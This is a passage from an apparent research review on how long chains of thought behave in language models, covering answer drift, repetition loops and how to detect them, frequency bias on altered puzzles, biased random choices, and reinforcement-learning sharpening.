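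These findings can be compatible with He and colleagues' because an ordinary chain of thought adds nothing new except the model's own words. In both studies, the models may be giving too much weight to the text in their context, which was their own arguments in He and colleagues' study and a handful of noisy results in Akke and colleagues'. Other observations by Akke and colleagues fit this explanation. The models mostly proposed candidates close to those already listed in the prompt, and did so more with reasoning than without. When the researchers removed the list but left the models a statistical tool with access to the same data, the models searched more widely, so the pull in this case came from the context and not only from the model's weights.

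### The answer now and the answer at the end

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities at any point partway through a chain of thought. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped there. The verdict is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it keeps going.

In their example, two chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. If stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second only 25%. Stopping would therefore improve the first chain's result and harm the second's, even though a forecast of the final result is the same for both.

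The verdict always has the martingale property, however badly the model reasons, because it already averages over everything the model might write next. If a model is likely to talk itself out of a correct answer, an accurate forecast of the ending takes this into account in advance. The commitment can drift, and the two are related by

commitment − verdict = −(expected drift still to come).

If a model would be right 75% of the time if it answered now and 50% of the time at the end of its chain of thought, the expected drift is −25 percentage points.

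If a researcher estimates belief by letting the model finish the same partial chain many times, the result is a verdict, and its slope will be zero apart from sampling error, even if the model always sticks to its first impression. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate the probabilities of all possible final answers for sixteen models on four sets of questions. The method can't detect drift, but it does show how these probabilities change during a chain. In one mathematics problem, 12 was the most probable answer at first and then lost probability to 18.

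In some chains the correct answer led throughout, in some it took the lead later, and in others it led at the start and then lost the lead. Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often each pattern occurred. The point at which an answer settled also varied more among chains from the same model on the same task than between models. The more accurate combinations of model and task tended to settle earlier and change their leading answer less often. Settling early is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, since a model that finds the right answer quickly should keep it.

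### How often does more thinking lose a correct answer?

If long reasoning pulled models back to familiar but wrong answers, the models should often lose correct ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics problems with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain of thought, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer. They chose 379 points where the model had just answered correctly, without regard to how the original chain ended, and let the model continue four times from each point.

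Continuing to reason after reaching the correct answer reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the 379 points tested, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, only 48% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98% at the other points. Something about those problems repeatedly led the model away from the right answer. It could be a wrong answer familiar from training or a tempting mathematical mistake, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

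Other evidence of harmful overthinking is partly a selection effect. Researchers often plot accuracy against length using only the chains that are still running. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the remaining chains are increasingly on hard ones. Suppose three of four chains have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Measured accuracy drops from 75% to 50%, although no chain has changed its answer.

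Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of successful chains finishing from real changes in the chains that kept running. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but the departure of successful chains lowered the average by 24.4. These departures accounted for the fall in every set-up where accuracy among unfinished chains fell, across several models and two sets of problems.

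They also inserted a sentence into the reasoning, at 90 of the points where the model's answer was correct, that falsely reported an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32% of the time and gave the inserted answer 64% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 94% of the time, almost the same as without the insertion. This is good evidence against automatic lock-in, at least in mathematics. But the model's own correct work was still in the context, so recovering from one false sentence may be easier than recovering from a chain that has been wrong from the start.

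Even if the correct answers had been used to stop every chain at the best moment, accuracy would have risen by only 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Within those limits, unfinished chains drift, on average, toward the correct answer.

### Decisions that come early

Many chains continue long after their answer has stopped changing. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over question answering, mathematics, search queries and the choice of software tools. After the last change, the model wrote 760 more tokens on average. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often shift from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping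 at that step shortened chains by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

Researchers sometimes use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from a model's internal activations, to claim that the model decides even earlier. A successful prediction shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model would give that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in arithmetic tasks that involve carrying digits, the answer a model favours usually becomes stably correct only near the end of the chain. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives a similar warning about inferring a model's reasoning from its activations.

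The evidence that models decide early is stronger for safety, where the model must choose whether to comply with a request or refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one chain that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the probe identified the refusal 84–95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself was almost useless for predicting this.

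Besides using the probe, Ri and colleagues cut chains off after 20% of their length and generated eight responses from each cut. These responses agreed about as closely as if 95 in 100 had made the same choice. Agreement at one point doesn't prove that the choice would survive further thinking, but the researchers also compared responses with thinking switched on and off. The majority decision was the same either way for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where thinking changed the decision, it made three of the models more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

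The models can deliberate about safety, but they seldom do, even when their reasoning appears to weigh both sides. In 15–34% of chains, the text switched at least once between arguments for refusing and for complying. Most of these switches had no significant effect on the final response, and about three quarters occurred when the model was already making the same choice at least 95% of the time. The few that did have an effect nearly always moved the response in the direction of the argument.

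Some of this is appropriate, since a plainly harmless request needs no deliberation. The results still show a disposition that exists before the reasoning starts and mostly persists through it. Ri and colleagues leave open whether it forms in pretraining or in post-training, so we can't count its persistence as a return to the statistics of the pretraining text.

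## Why do some long reasoning chains end in repetition?

In one contest problem, the letters A to L are randomly paired, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings. It then wrote that each word consists of two letters in order, restated this in slightly different words, and eventually repeated "so the word is the two letters in order" without stopping.

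A loop like this is the clearest case of an attractor inside a single chain of thought. The full text keeps growing, but the last few hundred tokens repeat the same passage, and only their position in the cycle changes.

### What counts as a loop

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of repetition loop in Google's Gemma 4 models. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase word for word. In a soft loop, its output still appears to progress. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model wrote 47 mostly correct entries, then "Volans" on all 41 remaining lines.

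Estimates of how often models loop depend heavily on the definition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a chain as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) occurs at least 20 times. By this standard, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its chains under greedy decoding. Requiring only 10 occurrences of a 10-gram would raise the figure to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model used several times.

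*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader definition of looping that includes any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases. By this definition, two versions of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning looped on 48.1% and 26.5% of attempts at problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. But the second version still got 42.5% of its looping attempts right, so many of them weren't stuck.

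### Which models loop?

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems, and all of them sometimes looped under greedy decoding. Smaller models looped more often. Among versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the looping rate was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion.

OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning it was trained on QwQ-32B's outputs. It looped in 30% of its reasoning chains, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly wouldn't loop more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

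Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, disagree about size and distillation. They wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and found no significant correlation with either. However, they also recorded whether a model repeated sentences (a statement loop) or digits (a numerical loop), and the two behave differently:

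| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 26% |

Within each family, larger models had fewer statement loops, as Pipis and colleagues would expect, but not consistently fewer numerical ones. Numerical loops may be a separate problem, since they were also common in models without reasoning training, which almost never had statement loops. Long decimals also often contain runs of repeated digits, which a model can get stuck repeating. As for distillation, Duan and colleagues point to a distilled 8-billion-parameter model that looped relatively little, but they don't compare it with its teacher under the same settings.

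Raising the temperature reduces looping. *Jais 3* (2026) reports on a family of Arabic and English models. After fine-tuning on examples, the 7-billion-parameter version looped in 18.8% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, some numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

Further training can nearly eliminate loops. After fine-tuning, the share of responses that looped ranged from 5.4% for the Jais 3 model with 375 billion parameters to 31.1% for the one with 0.9 billion. After further training, the finished models looped in 0.2–1.1% of responses, even at low temperatures chosen to provoke loops.

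### Two ways to get stuck

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first, which they call risk aversion, occurs when the step that would make progress is hard to learn but a step back to earlier reasoning is easy. Suppose the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7 and restates earlier reasoning with probability 0.3. The step that makes progress varies by problem, and the student hasn't learned to identify it among n candidates. The training objective then leads the student to spread the 0.7 evenly, giving each candidate 0.7/n. With five candidates, each gets 0.14, so restating, still at 0.3, becomes the most probable single step. Under greedy decoding, the student restates every time, even though the teacher would have made progress.

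To test this, they trained a model with 85 million parameters from scratch to find paths through small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The training examples were walks that, at each step, moved one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 or jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The model only has to choose between paths at the junction, and it failed to learn which branch was right. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, less than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to choose correctly and the loops disappeared.

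Raising the temperature broke the loops but didn't correct what the model had learned. In a version where the training walks sometimes took wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time, and its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

The second mechanism can occur even when nothing in the task is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk took a random branch, returned to the start if the branch was wrong, and tried again. The model should have given each branch a probability of 0.2, but it made small errors that persisted, so it ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into repeated trips down the same wrong branch, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling.

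The model's second-choice branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the persistence partly to what the model had learned, and not only to the branches it had already taken. When they changed the training walks to favour branches not yet visited, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal.

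Real chains of thought show behavior resembling both mechanisms. Pipis and colleagues cut off the chain about letter pairs just before its final loop, then had the student and the teacher each continue it five times under greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. At a temperature of 0.7, a judge model found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations but only 1 of the student's 50.

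In another problem, about numbers divisible by 22, the student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that a substantial share of failed chains on AIME problems also resume from a point the model has already found to be wrong. These cases fit the two mechanisms, but the graph experiments are stronger evidence because it is hard to list the possible steps in a real chain and measure their probabilities.

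### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop has begun, repetition itself makes further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first graph task, with exploration, by giving each training walk a 0.001 probability of being replaced by one that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. This made almost no difference early in a walk, but as a loop continued, the model's probability of jumping back to the start rose toward 1. Without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

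Bayes' rule explains how one example in a thousand can have such an effect. A round trip from the start to the junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping one, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by almost five. For an ideal learner, the probability of jumping back is 0.30 on the first visit to the junction, 0.39 on the fourth, 0.84 on the sixth and 0.99 on the eighth. Like the learner in the urn example, this one treats its own output as evidence, here about the kind of text it is writing. Pipis and colleagues suggest that real models also learn to continue repetition, from the few pretraining texts in which a passage repeats many times.

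Duan and colleagues examined two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, as they entered loops. The models' uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, fell sharply toward zero. Their internal activations at the same word also became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Some of this is unavoidable, because the recent text is the same each time.

Duan and colleagues' measurements of attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, give more evidence about the cause. The models attended mostly to the first tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text is all repetition, most of what influences the next token favours more repetition. The question is still in the context but has little influence, so the chain behaves more as if each step received only the latest output. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers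 didn't change the attention pattern to see whether the loops stopped.

Lazaridis and colleagues changed the weights of a small number of components in four Gemma 4 models, in one case just two neurons. Loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 responses on prompts and random seeds that they hadn't used to choose the changes. When the two larger models could write longer responses, though, their remaining failures shifted toward cycles of self-correction, with thousands of tokens rephrasing doubts about a fact the models still couldn't recall.

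### Warning signs before the text repeats

A reasoning chain can start to loop before any sentence repeats word for word. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping chains into 200 groups by the model's internal activations. Before the wording began to repeat, the chains were already cycling through the same few groups, using different words each time. Many of these sentences expressed doubt and began with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe".

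They used this to build an early-warning system for statement loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ for how much the model's activations resemble those in a loop. The system then keeps a running total,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. A single odd sentence has little effect, but a series of high scores pushes the total up. The system raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

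Across eight models, the detector caught 64–76% of loops before they began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal chains. These results are good evidence of a warning signal, but the false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use, where loops are rare. For Phi-4-reasoning, the detection rate was 74% and the false-alarm rate was 28%. At those rates, if 5% of chains loop, the detector would give about seven false alarms for every correct one.

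### Reasoning past the length of the training examples

A model may also have to reason for more steps than its training examples contained. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a much simpler task, linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of weights from example inputs and outputs. The training chains show a few steps of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error. The model learns to predict the next estimate from the current one and the example inputs and outputs. At test time, it repeats this for many more steps.

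In the cases that matter most, one component z of the estimate changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = r zₜ + u,

where u is what the examples add at each step and r determines how much of the current value carries over. Take u = 1 and start from zero. If the model has learned a correct update with r = 0.9, the value settles at 10. If r is exactly 1, nothing cancels what each step adds, and the value reaches 100 after 100 steps. Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation, and the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. If r is 1.1, each step also magnifies the existing error, and the value reaches about 138,000. They call this error amplification, and the error grows exponentially.

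With enough training chains, the model learns the correct update and can continue far beyond the length it was trained on. But when each problem contains few examples, adding training chains can at first make long reasoning worse. The model begins to use its current estimate before it has learned to use it correctly, so each step multiplies the existing error instead of only adding to it. With more chains, the error no longer grows without limit, and the model eventually learns to perform gradient descent. Small attention models with fewer simplifying assumptions also got worse before they improved as training chains were added.

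In both kinds of error, the estimate moves further and further from anything in the training chains instead of settling, so neither is a loop. A model can therefore fail at long reasoning without returning to its training data. A loop resembles amplification in that each repetition makes the next more likely, but a probability can't rise above 1, so the process ends in a stable cycle. The theory deals with numerical estimates, not text, so it doesn't show how often language models make either kind of error.

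### Is a loop a return to training statistics?

The tendency to repeat seems to come partly from training data. The graph experiment shows that a few looping examples are enough to make loops self-reinforcing, and Pipis and colleagues cite earlier research that found that repetition in models' outputs correlates with repetition in their training text. Repetition is rare in ordinary text, but text that has already repeated itself many times usually keeps repeating, and this conditional frequency is the relevant one.

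Post-training also affects how often models loop. Fine-tuning on examples, many of which contained reasoning, made loops more common in all six Jais 3 models and raised the average rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. Later training stages can reverse this. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the loop rate in that small reasoning model fell from 15.0% after fine-tuning to 0.4% after preference training and reinforcement learning.

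Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* argues more directly for a return to learned frequencies. It argues that models overuse certain tokens because of their training and choose them when uncertain. In an early version of one model, the tokens that most often began a loop were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%) and "Wait" (2.6%). Training the model to prefer other plausible tokens at the points where loops began cut loops from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses. The same method reduced the average loop rate for the Jais 3 models from 13.8% to 1.2%.

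This is strong evidence that the choice of a single token can determine whether a loop begins. It is weaker evidence that frequency in training explains the choice, because "the" is common in almost any English text and Liquid AI doesn't compare these shares with how often the same tokens occur in reasoning that doesn't loop.

The content of a loop depends much more on the particular chain. A model working on letter pairs repeats a sentence about letter pairs, and that sentence is unlikely to be common on the web. The list of constellations was apparently in alphabetical order, with Virgo on line 47 and Volans on line 48. The model had therefore almost reached the end of the alphabet with 40 lines left to fill. If frequency in the training text had determined which name it repeated, Orion would have been more likely.

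## Do frequent answers in the training text keep their advantage after long reasoning?

Most chains of thought end in an answer rather than a loop. If reasoning pulled that answer toward the training data, the model would give answers that are common in the pretraining text more often than it should, even when the question supports a different one. But there is also a theoretical reason to expect reasoning to move answers away from their base rates (how often they occur overall).

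### Linking things that rarely occur together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the fact that most documents cover only a few closely related topics. Pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France mention the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital is therefore more likely to answer correctly if it first writes "Paris".

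The same idea works for probabilities. As an invented example, suppose heavy rain often makes a river rise, and a high river often stops a ferry. The training text contains many reports about rain and the river, and many about the river and the ferry, but none about rain and the ferry. After heavy rain, the river is high 90% of the time. The ferry stops on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of days when it isn't. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, then

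P(ferry stops | rain) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that answers directly can do little better than give the ferry's base rate, because it has learned no direct connection between rain and the ferry. If heavy rain falls on 20% of days and the river is high on 10% of the other days, that base rate is 0.28. If the model considers the river first, it can combine two relationships it knows well, between rain and the river and between the river and the ferry, and reach 0.73.

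Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for chains of variables in which only neighbours appear together in the training data. Reasoning through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than answering directly, but some bias remains. In one variant of their analysis, the model's estimate for each link is a weighted average of the true probability and the base rate. If the true probability gets nine tenths of the weight at each link, the two-link answer about the ferry is 0.81 × 0.73 + 0.19 × 0.28, or 0.64, where 0.73 is the true probability and 0.28 is the base rate. With ten links, the true probability would get only 35% of the weight. So even in a theory where reasoning reduces bias, a long chain can move the answer back toward the base rate, though a direct answer would already be there.

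To test the theory, researchers trained small language models from scratch on invented worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, and never showed the models certain pairs of variables together. When each training example covered a neighbourhood of related variables, the models estimated the missing pairs more accurately if they first generated other variables. When the examples covered nearly all the variables at once, generating other variables first made little difference.

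Reasoning also moved the estimates slightly away from base rates. In one of the neighbourhood conditions, direct answers were already some way from the base rate, with an average squared distance of 0.115. This rose to 0.124 when the model chose its own intermediate steps and 0.134 when the researchers chose the best steps for it. When the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, the estimates stayed close to base rates with or without reasoning.

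In this account, reasoning still depends on the training data. It makes the frequency of the final answer matter less by using intermediate steps that are themselves frequent in that data. This works well as long as the usual next step is also the right one for the question.

### Messages that are easier to decode

Probable answers appear to keep an advantage even when the task leaves no room for judgement. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

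In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also did better on probable outputs when it translated from Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped words within a sentence. In all four tasks, it tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable.

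The frequency of the task mattered less. McCoy and colleagues compared common tasks with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Earlier models did much worse on some of the rare variants, but o1-preview scored 99.9% on the unusual acronyms and 100% on the usual ones, though it used far more tokens on the unusual ones. A gap in accuracy reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list more reliably in alphabetical order than in reverse. Model size probably matters too, since *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) shows that larger models learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss.

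A model's prior can affect its answer even when a task has only one correct answer, because a model that decodes letters imperfectly has uncertain evidence. In an invented example, a model has decoded "sta" and, judging by the cipher alone, gives the last letter an 80% chance of being g and a 20% chance of being y. If "stay" is 20 times as probable as "stag" in that sentence, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "stay", which is wrong. If checking the letter again raises that 80% to 99.9%, the odds become about 50 to 1 in favour of "stag". Reasoning can therefore weaken the effect of a prior without changing the prior itself.

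McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter as o1 writes each token, or when it compares several lines of reasoning and rates the one with the more probable answer as more plausible. They couldn't tell which, because OpenAI reveals how many thinking tokens the model used but not what they contain.

These figures describe a model from 2024. A current model might well decode nearly every message correctly, in which case accuracy wouldn't show any remaining difference, as happened with o1-preview on acronyms. Token counts would be a better measure. Also, a model can assign a high probability to a sentence that never occurs in its training text, so a probable sentence isn't necessarily a frequent one.

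### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

Altered versions of famous puzzles are a stronger test because the familiar answer conflicts with the evidence in the question. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick by having him leave on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick.

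Fascendini and colleagues also linked these errors to memorisation. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is close to evidence that frequent text causes the errors, but the researchers inferred familiarity from the models' recall and didn't count how often each riddle occurs in training text.

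Fascendini and colleagues say that none of the models had thinking switched on, so their results show how models answer before long reasoning, not how long reasoning changes those answers. The Gemini models may be exceptions, because they ran on default settings, and Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, report that users can't disable thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro or 3.0 Pro. But hidden reasoning wouldn't explain the results by itself, because Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy on altered riddles and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that lost the most.

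Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared models with thinking on and off. They altered 84 mathematics problems from the AIME contest and the MATH500 collection, and wrote 80 variations on ten well-known puzzles. In a variation on Fibonacci's rabbit problem, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence. The table shows how often four models answered correctly.

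| Model | Altered AIME problems: thinking off | Thinking on | Altered puzzles: thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 30% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% | 21% | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 46% | 66% | 66% |

Thinking greatly lowered the Qwen3 models' scores, lowered Claude's mainly on puzzles, and made no difference to Gemini's on puzzles. The smaller changes on AIME problems are within the margin of error. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 38% on the puzzles, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5-32B, the model Jang and colleagues paired it with. Long reasoning therefore doesn't always lead a model back to the familiar answer, and the differences probably depend on how developers trained each model.

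Misreading the puzzles doesn't fully explain the Qwen3 models' errors. A judge model checked the first 15 paragraphs of each response and found that Qwen3-32B had taken the changed conditions into account in 96% of its chains with thinking on and 84% of its responses with thinking off. It still gave more wrong answers with thinking on, so something must have gone wrong later.

### More thinking, more of the usual solution?

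Jang and colleagues also varied how long Qwen3-32B could think. When the model reached a limit, they inserted a sentence telling it to answer immediately. On the altered AIME problems, it was right 51% of the time with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 40% with 6,000, 36% with 10,000 and 30% with no such limit. On the original problems, accuracy rose across the same limits, from 29% to 50%, 57% and 73%. So longer thinking made the model worse at the altered problems even though it helped with the originals. The margins of error are around seven points, but accuracy on altered MATH500 problems also fell steadily, from 42% to 31%.

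When Jang and colleagues added a note telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. This suggests that frequency in the training text isn't the only cause of the model's mistakes. Some may come from treating the alterations as typing errors and correcting them. Users do make typing errors, and post-training may reward models for guessing what they meant.

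Another of their measurements looks more like drift but is harder to interpret. They compared each paragraph of a chain with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the chain went on. But if most wrong answers come from following the original solution, chains selected for their wrong answers are bound to resemble that solution more and more. Including all chains from a given starting point would make the comparison more informative.

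Other studies confirm that familiarity causes many of these mistakes. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variations, and many of the errors came from repeating a memorised solution that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models also make errors when the vocabulary of logic problems is changed, and attributes these errors to poor generalisation beyond the kind of material the models were trained on.

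Models seem to return to a familiar method more readily than to a familiar answer. *GeoLaux* (2025) changed only the numbers in 159 geometry problems, so the usual method still worked. Performance stayed about the same, and models almost never gave the old answers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered problems so that the original method fails, and its case studies found subtle forms of memorisation beyond word-for-word recall. This fits Prystawski and colleagues' account, in which a model chains together steps that often occur together, since the usual next step is wrong when a problem is altered this way.

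### Choosing at random

Bias is easy to see when a model is asked for a random choice, because we know how often each answer should appear. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. With thinking switched off, it always answered 42. With thinking on, it gave other numbers too, but its choices were still far from even.

Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 42 and 7 because these numbers are common in the training text, but they didn't count how often the numbers appear there. Some of the bias comes from the order of the options in the prompt. When they asked for a choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, which doesn't change how common the words are in the training text, the favourites became "left" and "right".

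In a November 2026 test, reasoning increased the bias. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When Qwen3.8 answered immediately, the rates at which it chose the letters differed from the stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points. With reasoning, the average error was 18.4 points. Except in the 50% case, Qwen3.8 chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies after reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did so in every reply, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960.

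But this wasn't a return to the training data, because the prompt determined which letter was likelier, and Foster swapped the letters and their order to cancel out any preference for one of them. The models behaved like the maximising learners in iterated learning, who always choose the most probable hypothesis. Reasoning is normally used to find the single best answer, but on this task a model that always picks the likelier letter has an average error of at least 15 points.

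Reasoning length has no consistent effect either. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write up to 500 words of analysis before simulating coins with various chances of heads. Longer analysis slightly improved Llama 3.1's results but not those of GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5, whose errors sometimes grew.

Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside. Foster gave his six models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points, about as low as chance allows. Gu and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models could reliably use reasoning to turn a random number in the prompt into a fair choice. The bias largely disappears once the context contains something that determines the answer. This suggests that learned preferences have most influence when the model has nothing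 else to go on, which is not the case for a difficult question with a definite answer.

In an older experiment, reasoning strengthened a model's habit of choosing answers against its base rates. *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each of the answer letters A to D when there was no real question, then gave it multiple-choice questions. These base rates accounted for 68% of the variation in how often the model chose each letter without reasoning, and 93% after up to 100 tokens of reasoning. The correlation was negative, and the model chose C almost every time even though C had the lowest base rate. A stronger correlation with base rates therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning pulls a model toward the answers it already favored.

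### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what was already there?

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. If this training only strengthens what the pretrained model already tended to write, long reasoning stays within limits set by the pretraining text. According to Jang and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way are more accurate but cover a narrower range of knowledge than models without such training.

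An invented example shows how both can be true. A pretrained model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 10% to 45%. But if it gets 50 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both at least once, and the trained model will solve only the first. In general, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

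1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt.

This way of measuring coverage also explains why people disagree about what the finding means. A language model that gives every token a probability above zero will produce any solution given enough attempts, just as random typing would. Whether the pretrained model "already had" a solution depends on how many attempts we allow. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in two, it has only increased a probability that was already above zero, but the model has a new ability for any practical purpose.

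Sharpening also needn't favour what is frequent. Suppose a pretrained model uses a common method in 60% of its attempts and a rare one in 5%, but the common method fails and the rare one works. Reinforcement learning rewards the rare method and can make it the usual one. The worry that training favours frequent answers is better founded when no reward separates good answers from bad, because training can then amplify a preference even if nothing justifies it.

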